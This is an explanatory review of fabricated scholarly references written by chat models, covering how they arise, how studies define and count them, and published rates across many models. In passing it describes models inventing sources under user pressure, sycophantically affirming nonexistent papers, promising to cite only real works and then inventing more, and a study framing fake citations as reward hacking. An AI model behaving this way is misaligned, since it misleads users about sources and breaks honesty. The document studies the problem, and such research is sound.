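# Fabricated references in chat models: how often they occur and how pressure to supply sources changes the rate

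## How a chat model comes to write a reference

A fabricated reference is a bibliographic entry for a work that does not exist. It gives a title, authors, a journal and a year, and often a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code used to link to an article). Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write such entries when a user asks for sources, and many of them end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers from three preprint servers and the medical archive PubMed Central. The share that matched no known work held steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then climbed. Zhao and colleagues estimate from the rise above the earlier level that 146,932 nonexistent references entered those four collections in 2025. Their data stop in August, so the figure assumes that the trend held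 for the rest of the year.

Researchers class fabricated references as a form of "hallucination", the general term for fluent model output that has no basis in fact. References are convenient to study because searching for a title usually shows whether the work exists. For that reason, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) proposed them as a "model organism" for hallucination research, like the fruit fly in genetics.

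### The first reports

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, published on 21 January, Hickman and a co-author (2023) described asking it to summarise economic research. Some references were correct, including Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory". Another got a Vernon Smith title slightly wrong and credited it to Charlie Plott. On perishable assets and price bubbles, ChatGPT cited two papers that do not exist. When the two pointed this out, it apologised, promised to use only existing papers, and cited two more that do not exist.

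Librarians encountered fabricated references when people asked them for works that no catalogue held. MSK Library's *ChatGPT and Fake Citations* describes a rise in such requests at a cancer hospital after ChatGPT's launch. Rozear and Park (2023) of Duke University, in a piece also titled *ChatGPT and Fake Citations*, warned readers on 9 March not to ask ChatGPT for a list of sources. Alkaissi and McFarlane had already reported plausible but entirely fictitious references, according to the literature review in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026).

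Researchers soon began counting fabricated references instead of relying on anecdotes. In April, Athaluri and colleagues (2023) checked the references in research proposals drafted by ChatGPT in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. In June, a New York court sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By September, Walters and Wilder (2023) could list six earlier systematic studies in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, to which they added their own.

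### One token at a time

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word; a rare surname may take three or four. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is finished. Write *c* for the user's request and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of a reference. The probability that the model writes exactly that reference is then a product with one factor per token:

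P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. The developer runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The program doesn't look anything up as it writes, and its weights contain no catalogue of publications that it could check a title against first.

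*GhostCite* (2026) notes that reference lists follow rigid templates, which makes their form easy for a model to reproduce. Walters and Wilder found that ChatGPT put every reference in American Psychological Association format, whether or not the work existed. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references in eight citation styles, and the style made no measurable difference to how often the details were wrong.

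Recalling a reference exactly is much harder than imitating one. After the words "European Educational Research", the token "Journal" is close to certain because the name recurs in thousands of documents. The third author's surname on a particular article may appear in only a handful. Suppose a reference contains fifteen such uncertain points and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at each. The whole reference will then be correct about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). An imitation avoids this problem because dozens of tokens would look equally natural at most of those points. The model is more likely to get famous works right because so many other papers repeat their details, which is probably why it got "Prospect Theory" right.

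The tokens a model has already written also affect the ones that follow. Once it has written the title of a work that doesn't exist, no author list can be correct, but the model still assigns probabilities to the next token, and the most likely names are those of people who work on the subject. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by asking a model, in separate sessions, who wrote a nonexistent paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model drew names from much the same pool each time, answering Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, without "A Survey" in the title.

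### The fields of a reference

In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, the education researcher Ben Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript submitted in December 2025 to a journal that Williamson edits. The manuscript's reference list credited Williamson with an article that Williamson had never written. The false reference resembles a real one, Williamson's *Digital education governance* (2016).

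| Field | Genuine article | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Digital education governance: An introduction | Education governance and datafication |
| Author | Ben Williamson | Ben Williamson |
| Venue | European Educational Research Journal | European Educational Research Journal |
| Year | 2016 | 2021 |
| Volume, issue, pages | 15(1), 3–13 | 20(3), 279–296 |
| DOI | 10.1177/1474904115616630 | none given |

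The phantom reference's title consists of three words that Williamson does use, all of them subjects of the real publications. Invented titles are often this close to real ones. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses the term "title drift" for a near-paraphrase of an existing title that is familiar enough to seem real but too different to match any record.

Author names had the lowest accuracy of the main descriptive fields in every model that Chen and colleagues tested. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, looked separately at references that named a real paper and carried an identifier leading to it. The journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and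 the model had made up the rest. In a wholly invented reference, the names may all belong to real people in the field who never wrote together.

The venue is the easiest field to get plausibly right, because each speciality has few journals and their names recur constantly. Williamson had published in the journal given in the phantom reference. The year is nearly as easy, since almost any recent one is plausible. Even the phantom's volume number, 20, fits its year, 2021, since the journal's volume 15 appeared in 2016. A reader who checked only these details would be reassured.

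Most of a DOI follows a pattern too. In the genuine article's DOI, 10.1177 stands for the publisher, the next eight digits are the journal's serial number, and the 15 after them is the year the article went online. Only the last six digits, 616630, are specific to the article. A model that has the pattern and guesses the ending will sometimes produce a working DOI that leads to something else. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to invented references. Twenty-one opened unrelated articles and twelve opened nothing. A real title can also appear with the wrong identifier. Topaz and colleagues found the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue beside the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

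So each field can pass a check by itself. The reference is wrong only because no single work matches all of them, and a reader has to look for the work to find that out.

The phantom reference has since spread, and variants have appeared. Williamson found the same title credited to Williamson and a colleague, Nelli Piattoeva, in a different journal. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study that treats the recurring entry as a predictable recombination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. That fits how a language model works, but it doesn't prove that one wrote the first copy. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay traced a phantom credited to the same pair and found papers citing it that were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though those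 papers are of such poor quality that their dates may be wrong. People have long garbled references by copying them without reading the source or by merging two papers into one, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) makes the general point that readers can't tell from a recombined reference alone what produced it.

### Memory and search

Everything so far concerns closed-book answering, in which the model uses only what it learned in training. Tay compares this to asking a person to cite papers without letting them check whether they remembered correctly. Chen et al. and Topaz et al. both tested models this way.

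Alternatively, software around the model can retrieve sources by querying a search engine or database and adding the results to the text the model continues. The model can then copy the right surname from a few hundred tokens back, which is far easier than recalling it. Many current chat products search the web before they answer. But the model still writes the reference token by token and can make mistakes, which is why *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) argues that connecting a model to a database does not solve the problem.

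Some academic search tools therefore don't let the model write references. In the design that Tay describes, each retrieved passage has a unique code, and the model writes only that code. Ordinary software then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the stored reference. Searching the open web doesn't guarantee that a reference is real, because fabricated references appear there too. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the fabricated paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, it responded that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it.

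### From base model to assistant

Training on raw text produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first three entries of a reference list, it will write a fourth because a fourth usually followed in its training text, and the task doesn't require the fourth work to exist.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations and learns to answer a question instead of, say, following it with more questions. In preference optimisation, which comes next, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. These last two methods overlap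 in practice, since the grader is often a model trained to predict human preferences.

Post-training seems to have little effect on how accurately a model recalls references. Chen and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of one open model, Qwen3-30B, and found hardly any difference in the accuracy of any field when they asked for fifteen references at a time. But every answer had to include a title, authors, venue, year and DOI, so the study tested recall and did not let the model refuse. Post-training can still affect whether an assistant attempts a reference at all.

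Abstention means declining to give a source or saying that one is not known. It is uncommon when models are asked for references. Only two of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined often, stating that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information. One family of theories holds that training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants. A sycophantic model may give details of a paper because the user insists that it exists.

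Pressure to supply sources is anything in a request or conversation that makes an answer without a source look like a failure. Researchers often build it into their prompts, as when Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature reviews with at least 20 references each. In ordinary use it can be much milder. A student quoted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) had received some insights from a chatbot, asked about the sources, and got "fake ones that don't exist". The student's question presupposed that the insights came from particular works, so a list of references fitted it. If the chatbot had answered closed-book, however, the accurate reply was that the insights came from no work it could look up.

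## What counts as a fabricated reference, and how the rate is counted

A reference is clearly fabricated when nobody can find its title, its authors or anything like them. But models often get a reference partly right, and researchers disagree about how much of it must match a real work for the reference to count as real. They also treat references they can't trace in different ways, and some calculate the rate per reference while others calculate it per answer. These choices can more than double the published rate for the same model output.

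### Sorting the difficult cases

The mildest error is a wrong detail, such as the year. If the title and authors are right, a reader can still find the work, so researchers generally call this a metadata error and count the reference as real. Walters and Wilder, who checked ChatGPT's references by hand, treated a wrong journal name the same way. Among the references to real works in their sample, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one such error, most often in the date or in the volume, issue or page numbers. For older works, the models often gave the date the text went online instead of the publication date.

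A reference that combines a real title with another work's authors is harder to classify. Walters and Wilder would count it as fabricated, because they accepted a work as real only if they found one that matched, or nearly matched, both the title and the authors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, also counts it as fabricated, but the test is whether the other details still identify the work that the title names. A reference with a garbled surname passes because the work is still identifiable, while one with a different paper's authors fails because no single work has both that title and those authors. Naboulsi's rule doesn't explicitly cover invented authors. It might accept such a reference, since the title, journal and year could still identify one paper, but Walters and Wilder would count it as fabricated.

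Studies also disagree about how to treat bad DOIs. Naboulsi counts a reference with a dead DOI as real if the title, authors and year identify a paper, but counts it as fabricated if the DOI opens a different paper. Under this strict rule, the cardiovascular reference with the orthodontics identifier, which Topaz and colleagues found, would count as fabricated, even though a search for its title would find the study at once. Walters and Wilder recorded bad links separately and did not use them to decide whether a work was real.

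It can be hard to decide how far a title must differ from the real one before the reference counts as fabricated. *GhostCite*, which also checked 2.2 million references in published papers, describes a reference from 2021 to Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Searches for that title found nothing, but the two had published "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a long subtitle, at the conference that the reference named. The researchers therefore recorded a metadata error. They would have had much less reason to do so if the authors and conference hadn't matched. Language models aren't the only source of nearly correct titles. Sixteen papers in the same collection cite a machine-learning method called AugMix under a title it never had, and the researchers think the mistake came from the "cite" button on OpenReview,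 a website for reviewing papers.

Some references can't be confirmed as either real or fabricated. Google Scholar has a record of a 2018 article on detecting hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip) because other papers cite it, but the *GhostCite* researchers found no copy and no trace of it in the journal's archive. They suspected it was an internal or restricted document, but still counted it as a "ghost citation", their term for any reference they can't trace.

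Other studies keep a separate category for unresolved references, which matters most where databases are incomplete. The main scholarly indexes leave out US court rulings, so Naboulsi looked for those in CourtListener, an online archive of rulings, and classed any missing from it as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Publishers' access rules can also leave references unresolved. When Naboulsi used a language model with web search to re-check 6,852 references, 188 remained unverifiable. According to the model's output, a website had refused access for at least 45 of those.

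A reference can also point to a real work that doesn't support the claim it is attached to. This is an unsupported citation, not a fabricated one, and a program that only compares titles, authors and dates can't detect it. Naboulsi planned to report such cases separately, but the checking model reported none because it was instructed not to grade whether the claim was supported. A model with a low fabrication rate may still cite many real papers for claims they don't support.

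*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* labels each field of a reference separately. A wrong field is "substituted" if it comes from another real work, "fabricated" if it is invented, and otherwise missing or partially correct. The study gave three models with web search the titles and author names of real papers and asked for complete entries. It accepted the details of any published version, because a preprint and a journal article can have different years and venues. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Each entry had about eight fields that could be checked, so if errors were spread at random, only about 23% of entries would have been fully correct. The errors therefore evidently cluster in particular entries. About half the entries contained an error, but only 1.8% of fields were fabricated, and either figure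 is a fair description of the output.

### How a program checks a reference

Checking by hand is slow. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references this way, but studies of tens or hundreds of thousands use a program. The program first parses each reference in the model's answer into its title, authors, venue, year and DOI. A parsing mistake can make a real work impossible to find, so if every search fails, the *GhostCite* program has a language model parse the reference again and then repeats the searches.

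The program then queries databases such as Crossref, where publishers record the details of works with DOIs, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which are large indexes that also include many preprints. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, the program looks up the DOI in Crossref if the model gave one. It also searches Semantic Scholar and Crossref for the title and keeps up to five candidates from each.

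Next it scores how closely each candidate resembles the reference. The same study uses this formula:

s = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap between the authors' surnames, and *v* the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year score *y* is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the years differ by one, and 0 otherwise. The title has the largest weight because it best distinguishes one work from another.

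Finally, the program labels each reference by comparing its best score with fixed cut-offs. It labels the reference "existing" if the score is at least 0.85, "unresolved" if it is at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and "fabricated" if it is lower or if the program found no candidate.

Other studies follow the same steps with different rules. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives up to 60 points for a matching title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, 65 to 79 is a "probable" match, and anything lower is "hallucinated". The main results count probable matches as hallucinated too.

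*GhostCite* compares only titles and requires a similarity above 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. The researchers chose this threshold after finding that only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of references written by models.

The same reference can count as fabricated under one rule and not under another. For example, a model might cite Ben Williamson's "Digital education governance: An introduction" with the correct journal and year, but attribute it to three people who wrote a different article together.

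| Source of the rule | Result for this reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Naser | 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 | Confirmed |
| *GhostCite* | Title similarity of 1.0 | Valid |
| *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* | 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 | Unresolved |
| Naboulsi | Authors belong to another real work | Fabricated |
| Walters and Wilder | Title matches, authors do not | Fabricated |

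If the model gets the author, journal and year right but leaves off the subtitle, "An introduction", most readers would call the reference correct. Naser measures title similarity by dividing the number of words the two titles share by the number of distinct words across both. Here that gives 3/5, or 0.6, and a total score of 36 + 20 + 20 = 76. That score makes the match only probable, so Naser would count the reference as hallucinated in the main results.

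*GhostCite* compares titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The shortened title scores well below 0.9 against the full one, so the reference is counted as invalid. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* gives full marks when one title contains every word of the other, so the same reference scores 1.00 and is counted as existing. Its program marks the wrong authors as doubtful, while the other two programs accept the wrong authors but reject the missing subtitle.

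### What a threshold does

Naser's paper, which covers 69,557 references from ten models, gives enough detail to show how much the hallucination rate depends on the cut-off. The next table shows the rate at four cut-offs, calculated from the paper's totals and its breakdown of the unconfirmed references.

| References count as hallucinated if they score below | Share of all references |
|---|---|
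| 80 (the paper's main rule) | 41.7% |
| 65 | 17.4% |
| 50 | about 4.5% |
| 30 | about 2.5% |

Moving the cut-off from 80 to 65 reclassifies 16,939 references. It also changes the models' ranking. Kimi-k2.5 moves from sixth of the ten to last, and Llama 4 Scout from ninth to sixth. Naser writes that all but two models move by at most one place, but in the paper's table four models move further.

Naser's validation supports the paper's description of the strict hallucination rates as "conservative upper bounds". Naser had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, search the web for 75 references from each of the three groups. The model classified as real all 75 confirmed matches, 71 of the 75 probable matches and 8 of the 75 references labelled hallucinated. Elsewhere, the paper calls the strict rates "conservative estimates" of hallucination, which suggests instead that the true rates are at least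 as high.

If those proportions hold for the whole collection, about 16,000 of the 16,939 probable matches are real works that the main results count as hallucinated. About 1,300 of the lowest-scoring references are also real. The corrected rate would then be about 17%, and the published 41.7% is about two and a half times that. The references were checked by a small model, not a person, and it may too often count a near miss as a match. But the strict rate would be right only if the model were wrong about nearly every probable match.

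The same problem affects Naser's account of how models go wrong. The paper classes 58.3% of the 29,028 unconfirmed references as "probable real" (scores of 65–79), 31% as "near misses" (50–64), 4.7% as "distant chimeras" (30–49) and 6.0% as "fabrications" (below 30). Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. But if 71 in 75 of the "probable real" references are real, most of this largest group are not hallucinations of any kind.

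The lower groups don't separate distortion from invention either. If the program finds a real paper with the same author and year, a made-up title gets 40 points before its words are compared. If the two titles also share two of the ten distinct words between them, the total is 52, and the invented work is classed as a "near miss". The phantom article "Education governance and datafication", credited to Williamson, has the same author as the genuine article but a different year, and the titles share two of seven distinct words. Scored against the genuine article, it gets 37, so this invented work would be classed as a "distant chimera".

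### References, answers and abstentions

A fabrication rate also depends on what the researcher divides by. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten questions. The model declines to give sources for four and gives five references for each of the other six. Of those 30 references, 15 are real, 9 are unresolved and 6 are fabricated. The fabricated references appear in four of the six answers.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
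|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references, out of all references | 6 / 30 | 20% |
| Fabricated references, leaving out the unresolved | 6 / 21 | 29% |
| Fabricated and unresolved references, out of all references | 15 / 30 | 50% |
| Answers with a fabricated reference, out of all answers | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Answers with a fabricated reference, out of those that cite anything | 4 / 6 | 67% |

Naboulsi counts an answer as fabricated if any of its references is. By that measure, 33.6% of all the answers analysed contained a fabrication, as did 56.3% of the answers that cited something. The first figure treats an answer without references as free of fabrication. Naboulsi chose this deliberately, because declining to give a reference is the honest response when no source exists. A model can therefore improve its score by declining. A rate per reference leaves out answers without references, so a model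 that always guesses can look the same as one that declines whenever it is unsure.

Counting answers also has a drawback, because longer reference lists score worse. If each reference has an independent probability *p* of being fabricated, the probability that a list of *n* contains at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 20%, that is 67% for five references and 89% for ten. A prompt that produces more references will raise this rate even if each one is no more likely to be fabricated.

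An average per reference can also mislead, because fabrications may cluster in certain questions. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* also reports the share of references confirmed for each question. Under the plain prompt, the two smaller open models had 7% and 9% of their references confirmed overall, but in most of the study's conditions, their typical question had no confirmed references.

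Researchers also exclude some output before calculating the rate. For the *GhostCite* benchmark, researchers asked 13 models for 375,440 references in a fixed format and could extract 331,809. The rest don't affect any model's rate. One model followed the format less than half the time, so its rate covers only its correctly formatted answers.

Naser's denominator of 69,557 references covers every prompt in the study, including some that gave the model a list of papers and told it to choose five. References copied from a list should nearly all be real, which would explain why the overall rate of 41.7% is lower than the rates for both kinds of request without a list, 55.0% for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for "recent" ones. As a measure of closed-book fabrication, the overall rate is raised by its cut-off and lowered by its denominator, and the paper doesn't give the figures needed to correct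 for both.

### Agreement with human checkers

The simplest way to test a program that checks references is to have people look up a sample of the same references. For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, the researchers searched for 100 references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index.

| Program's label | People: existing | People: unresolved | People: fabricated |
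|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The program and the people agreed on 75 references. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The program was usually right when it classified a reference as real or fabricated. Most of the disagreement came from the references it left unresolved, of which 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

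That matters because between 36% and 61% of the references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. For Claude Sonnet under the plain prompt, the program classified 16% as fabricated and 46% as unresolved. Splitting the unresolved references in the proportions that the human checkers found raises the fabricated share to about 37%. This assumes that the 35 sampled references are typical of every model and prompt, which nobody has checked. Still, the published fabrication rates here are probably too low, whereas Naser's strict rates, which count every doubtful case as fabricated, are too high.

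A program's reliability also depends on how common fabrications are in the references it checks. The *GhostCite* researchers looked up 400 model-written references that their program had marked invalid, and 392 were invalid. Of the other eight, four were not papers, three were real but poorly indexed, and one came from outside the field.

They then ran the program on 2.2 million references in published papers. It flagged 2,530, of which people confirmed only 739 (29%) as invalid. Another 1,301 were valid, and 490 were websites, code repositories and the like. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one genuine reference in a thousand, but only about one published reference in 3,000 was confirmed as invalid, so even that small error rate produced more false alarms than correct flags. About half of the model-written references were invalid, so false alarms made up only a small share of the flags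 there.

Naboulsi first checked references against databases alone and found that this was not enough. Naboulsi also labelled 50 references by hand, without seeing the program's verdicts, and the database stage agreed with those labels on 23 of them (46%). Since 44 of the 50 were real, at least 21 of the 27 disagreements must have been real works that the database stage failed to confirm.

Naboulsi therefore added a second stage, in which a language model searched the web for any reference the databases had not confirmed. Agreement rose to 96%, but a program that labeled every reference real would have scored 88% on the same sample.

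A harder test used 150 references, chosen to include more fabrications. After weighting the sample to match the full collection, the two stages together were right 72% of the time, while calling every reference real would have been right 55% of the time. They caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the references they called fabricated were in fact fabricated. Naboulsi did all the human labelling in both tests, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

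The harder test also exposed errors in the database stage. Only 12 of the 20 references it had marked as real actually were. Naboulsi had the searching model re-check 6,852 such references, all from answers whose verdict could still change, and it classified 1,836 of them as fabricated. Among answers that cited references, the share with at least one fabrication rose from 50.6% to 56.3%.

Another problem was that the searching model's behaviour changed during the study. It judged 31,980 references in the main run. According to its own output, it did no checking for 1.6% of the first 16,500 references and 12.9% of the next 7,500. Between these two batches, the share it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of questions and models barely changed. Even on questions about well-known works, where most references should be real, the share it labelled real fell from 66% to 55%.

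The model searched as much for the last 7,980 references as it had at the start, yet it still judged 50% of them fabricated. Naboulsi could not establish why. Some of the change came from the model calling the kinds of cases fabricated that it had earlier called unverifiable. When it judged 250 of the early references again, 29 changed from unverifiable to fabricated and only 3 from fabricated to unverifiable.

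Drift of this kind makes the absolute rates uncertain, but it would distort a comparison between two prompts only if it affected one more than the other. Naboulsi tested for that in several ways and found one sign of it, mainly in answers to a prompt that allowed the model to admit uncertainty. A further check on 500 re-judged references found no difference between prompts, but it had only about 62 references per prompt in each period and could have missed a small difference. Naboulsi therefore advises readers to rely on the direction and size of the differences and to treat the rates as rough estimates.

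## How often models invent scholarly references

Published fabrication rates for individual models range from about 10% to 98%. Much of that range comes from real differences between models, but the rate also depends on the subject, the wording of the request and the scoring. Two tests of the same model can produce rates that differ by a factor of two. The earliest studies covered one or two versions of ChatGPT, and researchers looked up every reference by hand.

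### References checked by hand

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 topics and asked for a paper of about 2,000 words on each, citing at least five scholarly works. The topics were typical of first-year writing courses at American universities, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The 84 papers cited 636 works. The researchers looked through the journal issue in which a work should have appeared before calling it fabricated.

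| Type of work | Fabricated by GPT-3.5 | Fabricated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All works | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Journal articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on articles and books but no better on book chapters. A chapter has its own title and authors, and the book has another title and usually different editors, so a model has more to recall. More than half of the chapters that GPT-3.5 invented were in books that don't exist either. Invented articles, by contrast, were nearly always attributed to a real journal.

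Only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and free of substantive errors. GPT-3.5 was free at the time and GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so many people presumably used the less accurate model.

Six smaller studies had already counted ChatGPT's fabricated references. Day studied geography, and the other five studied medicine: Gravel and colleagues, Wagner and Ertl-Wagner, Hueber and Kleyer, Athaluri and colleagues, and Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. Walters and Wilder summarise the six studies' results as follows.

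| Study | Field | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Geography | 18 | 94% |
| Gravel and colleagues | Medicine | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | Radiology | 343 | 64% |
| Hueber and Kleyer | Medicine | 19 | 58% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Medicine | 115 | 47% |
| Athaluri and colleagues | Medicine | 178 | 17% |
| All six | | 732 | 51% |

The combined figure of 51% is not very meaningful, because nearly half of the references come from the radiology study. The other five studies average about 62%. The 17% at the bottom covers only journal articles, and Walters and Wilder think it might be as high as 23% with chapters and websites included.

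Bhattacharyya and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers, one for each combination of three themes and ten specialities. It invented 54 of the 115 references (47%). Another 53 (46%) were real but wrong in some detail, and only 8 (7%) were entirely correct. Of the real references, 87% contained an error, twice the 43% that Walters and Wilder found for the same model in the same month. The most likely reason is that Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked for each article's PMID, its serial number in the PubMed database, which was wrong in more than 90% of the references.

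The rate also varied with the paper's theme and speciality. GPT-3.5 invented 66% of the references in papers on healthcare disparities, but only about 35% in papers on prevention or recent advances. Across specialities, the rate ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but each speciality had only three papers and about a dozen references, so one paper with many invented references could change its rate a great deal.

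Estimates from later hand-checked studies also vary. Suppadungsuk and colleagues found that 31% of 610 references on kidney disease were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues cite five tests from 2023 to 2025, including the one by Linardon and colleagues, with rates from 19.9% to 91.4%. The highest rate comes from Chelli and colleagues, who in 2024 compared ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on references for systematic reviews.

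### Tests of many models

Automatic checking let researchers test many models on the same prompts. *GhostCite*, published in February 2026, tested 13 models, each from a different developer, in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, the researchers named a field and a representative paper, asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, and told the model not to apologise or return an empty list, so it had no acceptable way to decline. Overall, about half of the references were invalid.

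The researchers ran half of the prompts with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and their main results combine both halves. The table also gives the rates without search, which better measure what a model produces from memory.

| Model | All runs | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 23.8% |
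| Kimi K2 | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% |

Several of the models near the bottom are small, and size seems to matter. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, whenever a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. But size and general ability can't explain the whole ranking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both among the leading models of mid-2025, each invented several times as many references as DeepSeek V3.1. Knowing whether the developer has released the model's weights doesn't help either. Topaz and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, fabricated less often than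 10 of the 15 proprietary models, while OpenAI's two downloadable models fabricated 79% and 89% of the time.

Naser tested ten models, mostly developers' smaller and cheaper ones, on 101 topics in four fields. These are the rates under the paper's strict rule.

| Model | References | Counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% |
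| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% |

Naser reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with the newer GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with the newer Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have changed the training data or made the model more cautious in ways that backfired, or may simply not have tested references, but has no evidence to choose between these explanations. Under the paper's looser scoring cut-off, the gap shrinks to about 7 percentage points for OpenAI and 4 for Anthropic.

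A more serious problem with the OpenAI comparison is that Naser's totals seem to include papers that models picked from supplied lists. The paper doesn't report the number of picks, but the design allows a rough estimate. Each model gave 1,515 answers, covering 101 topics with three repetitions. Of these, 303 responded to a request for "seminal" papers, 303 to a request for recent ones, and 303 to a control prompt that asked for no references. In the remaining 606, the model chose five papers from a list, which gives about 3,030 picks per model.

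The requests without a list asked for at least eight papers. A model that gave exactly eight each time would produce 4,848 references from memory, and 7,878 including its picks from the lists. GPT-4o-mini produced 7,824, so the estimate seems about right. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555. If it made all its picks from the lists, it gave about 525 references from memory, fewer than one per answer.

Picking a reference from a list is much easier for a model than recalling one. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models chose papers from records they were given, and each cited anything outside those records at most 1.2% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so only 0.2% of the time.

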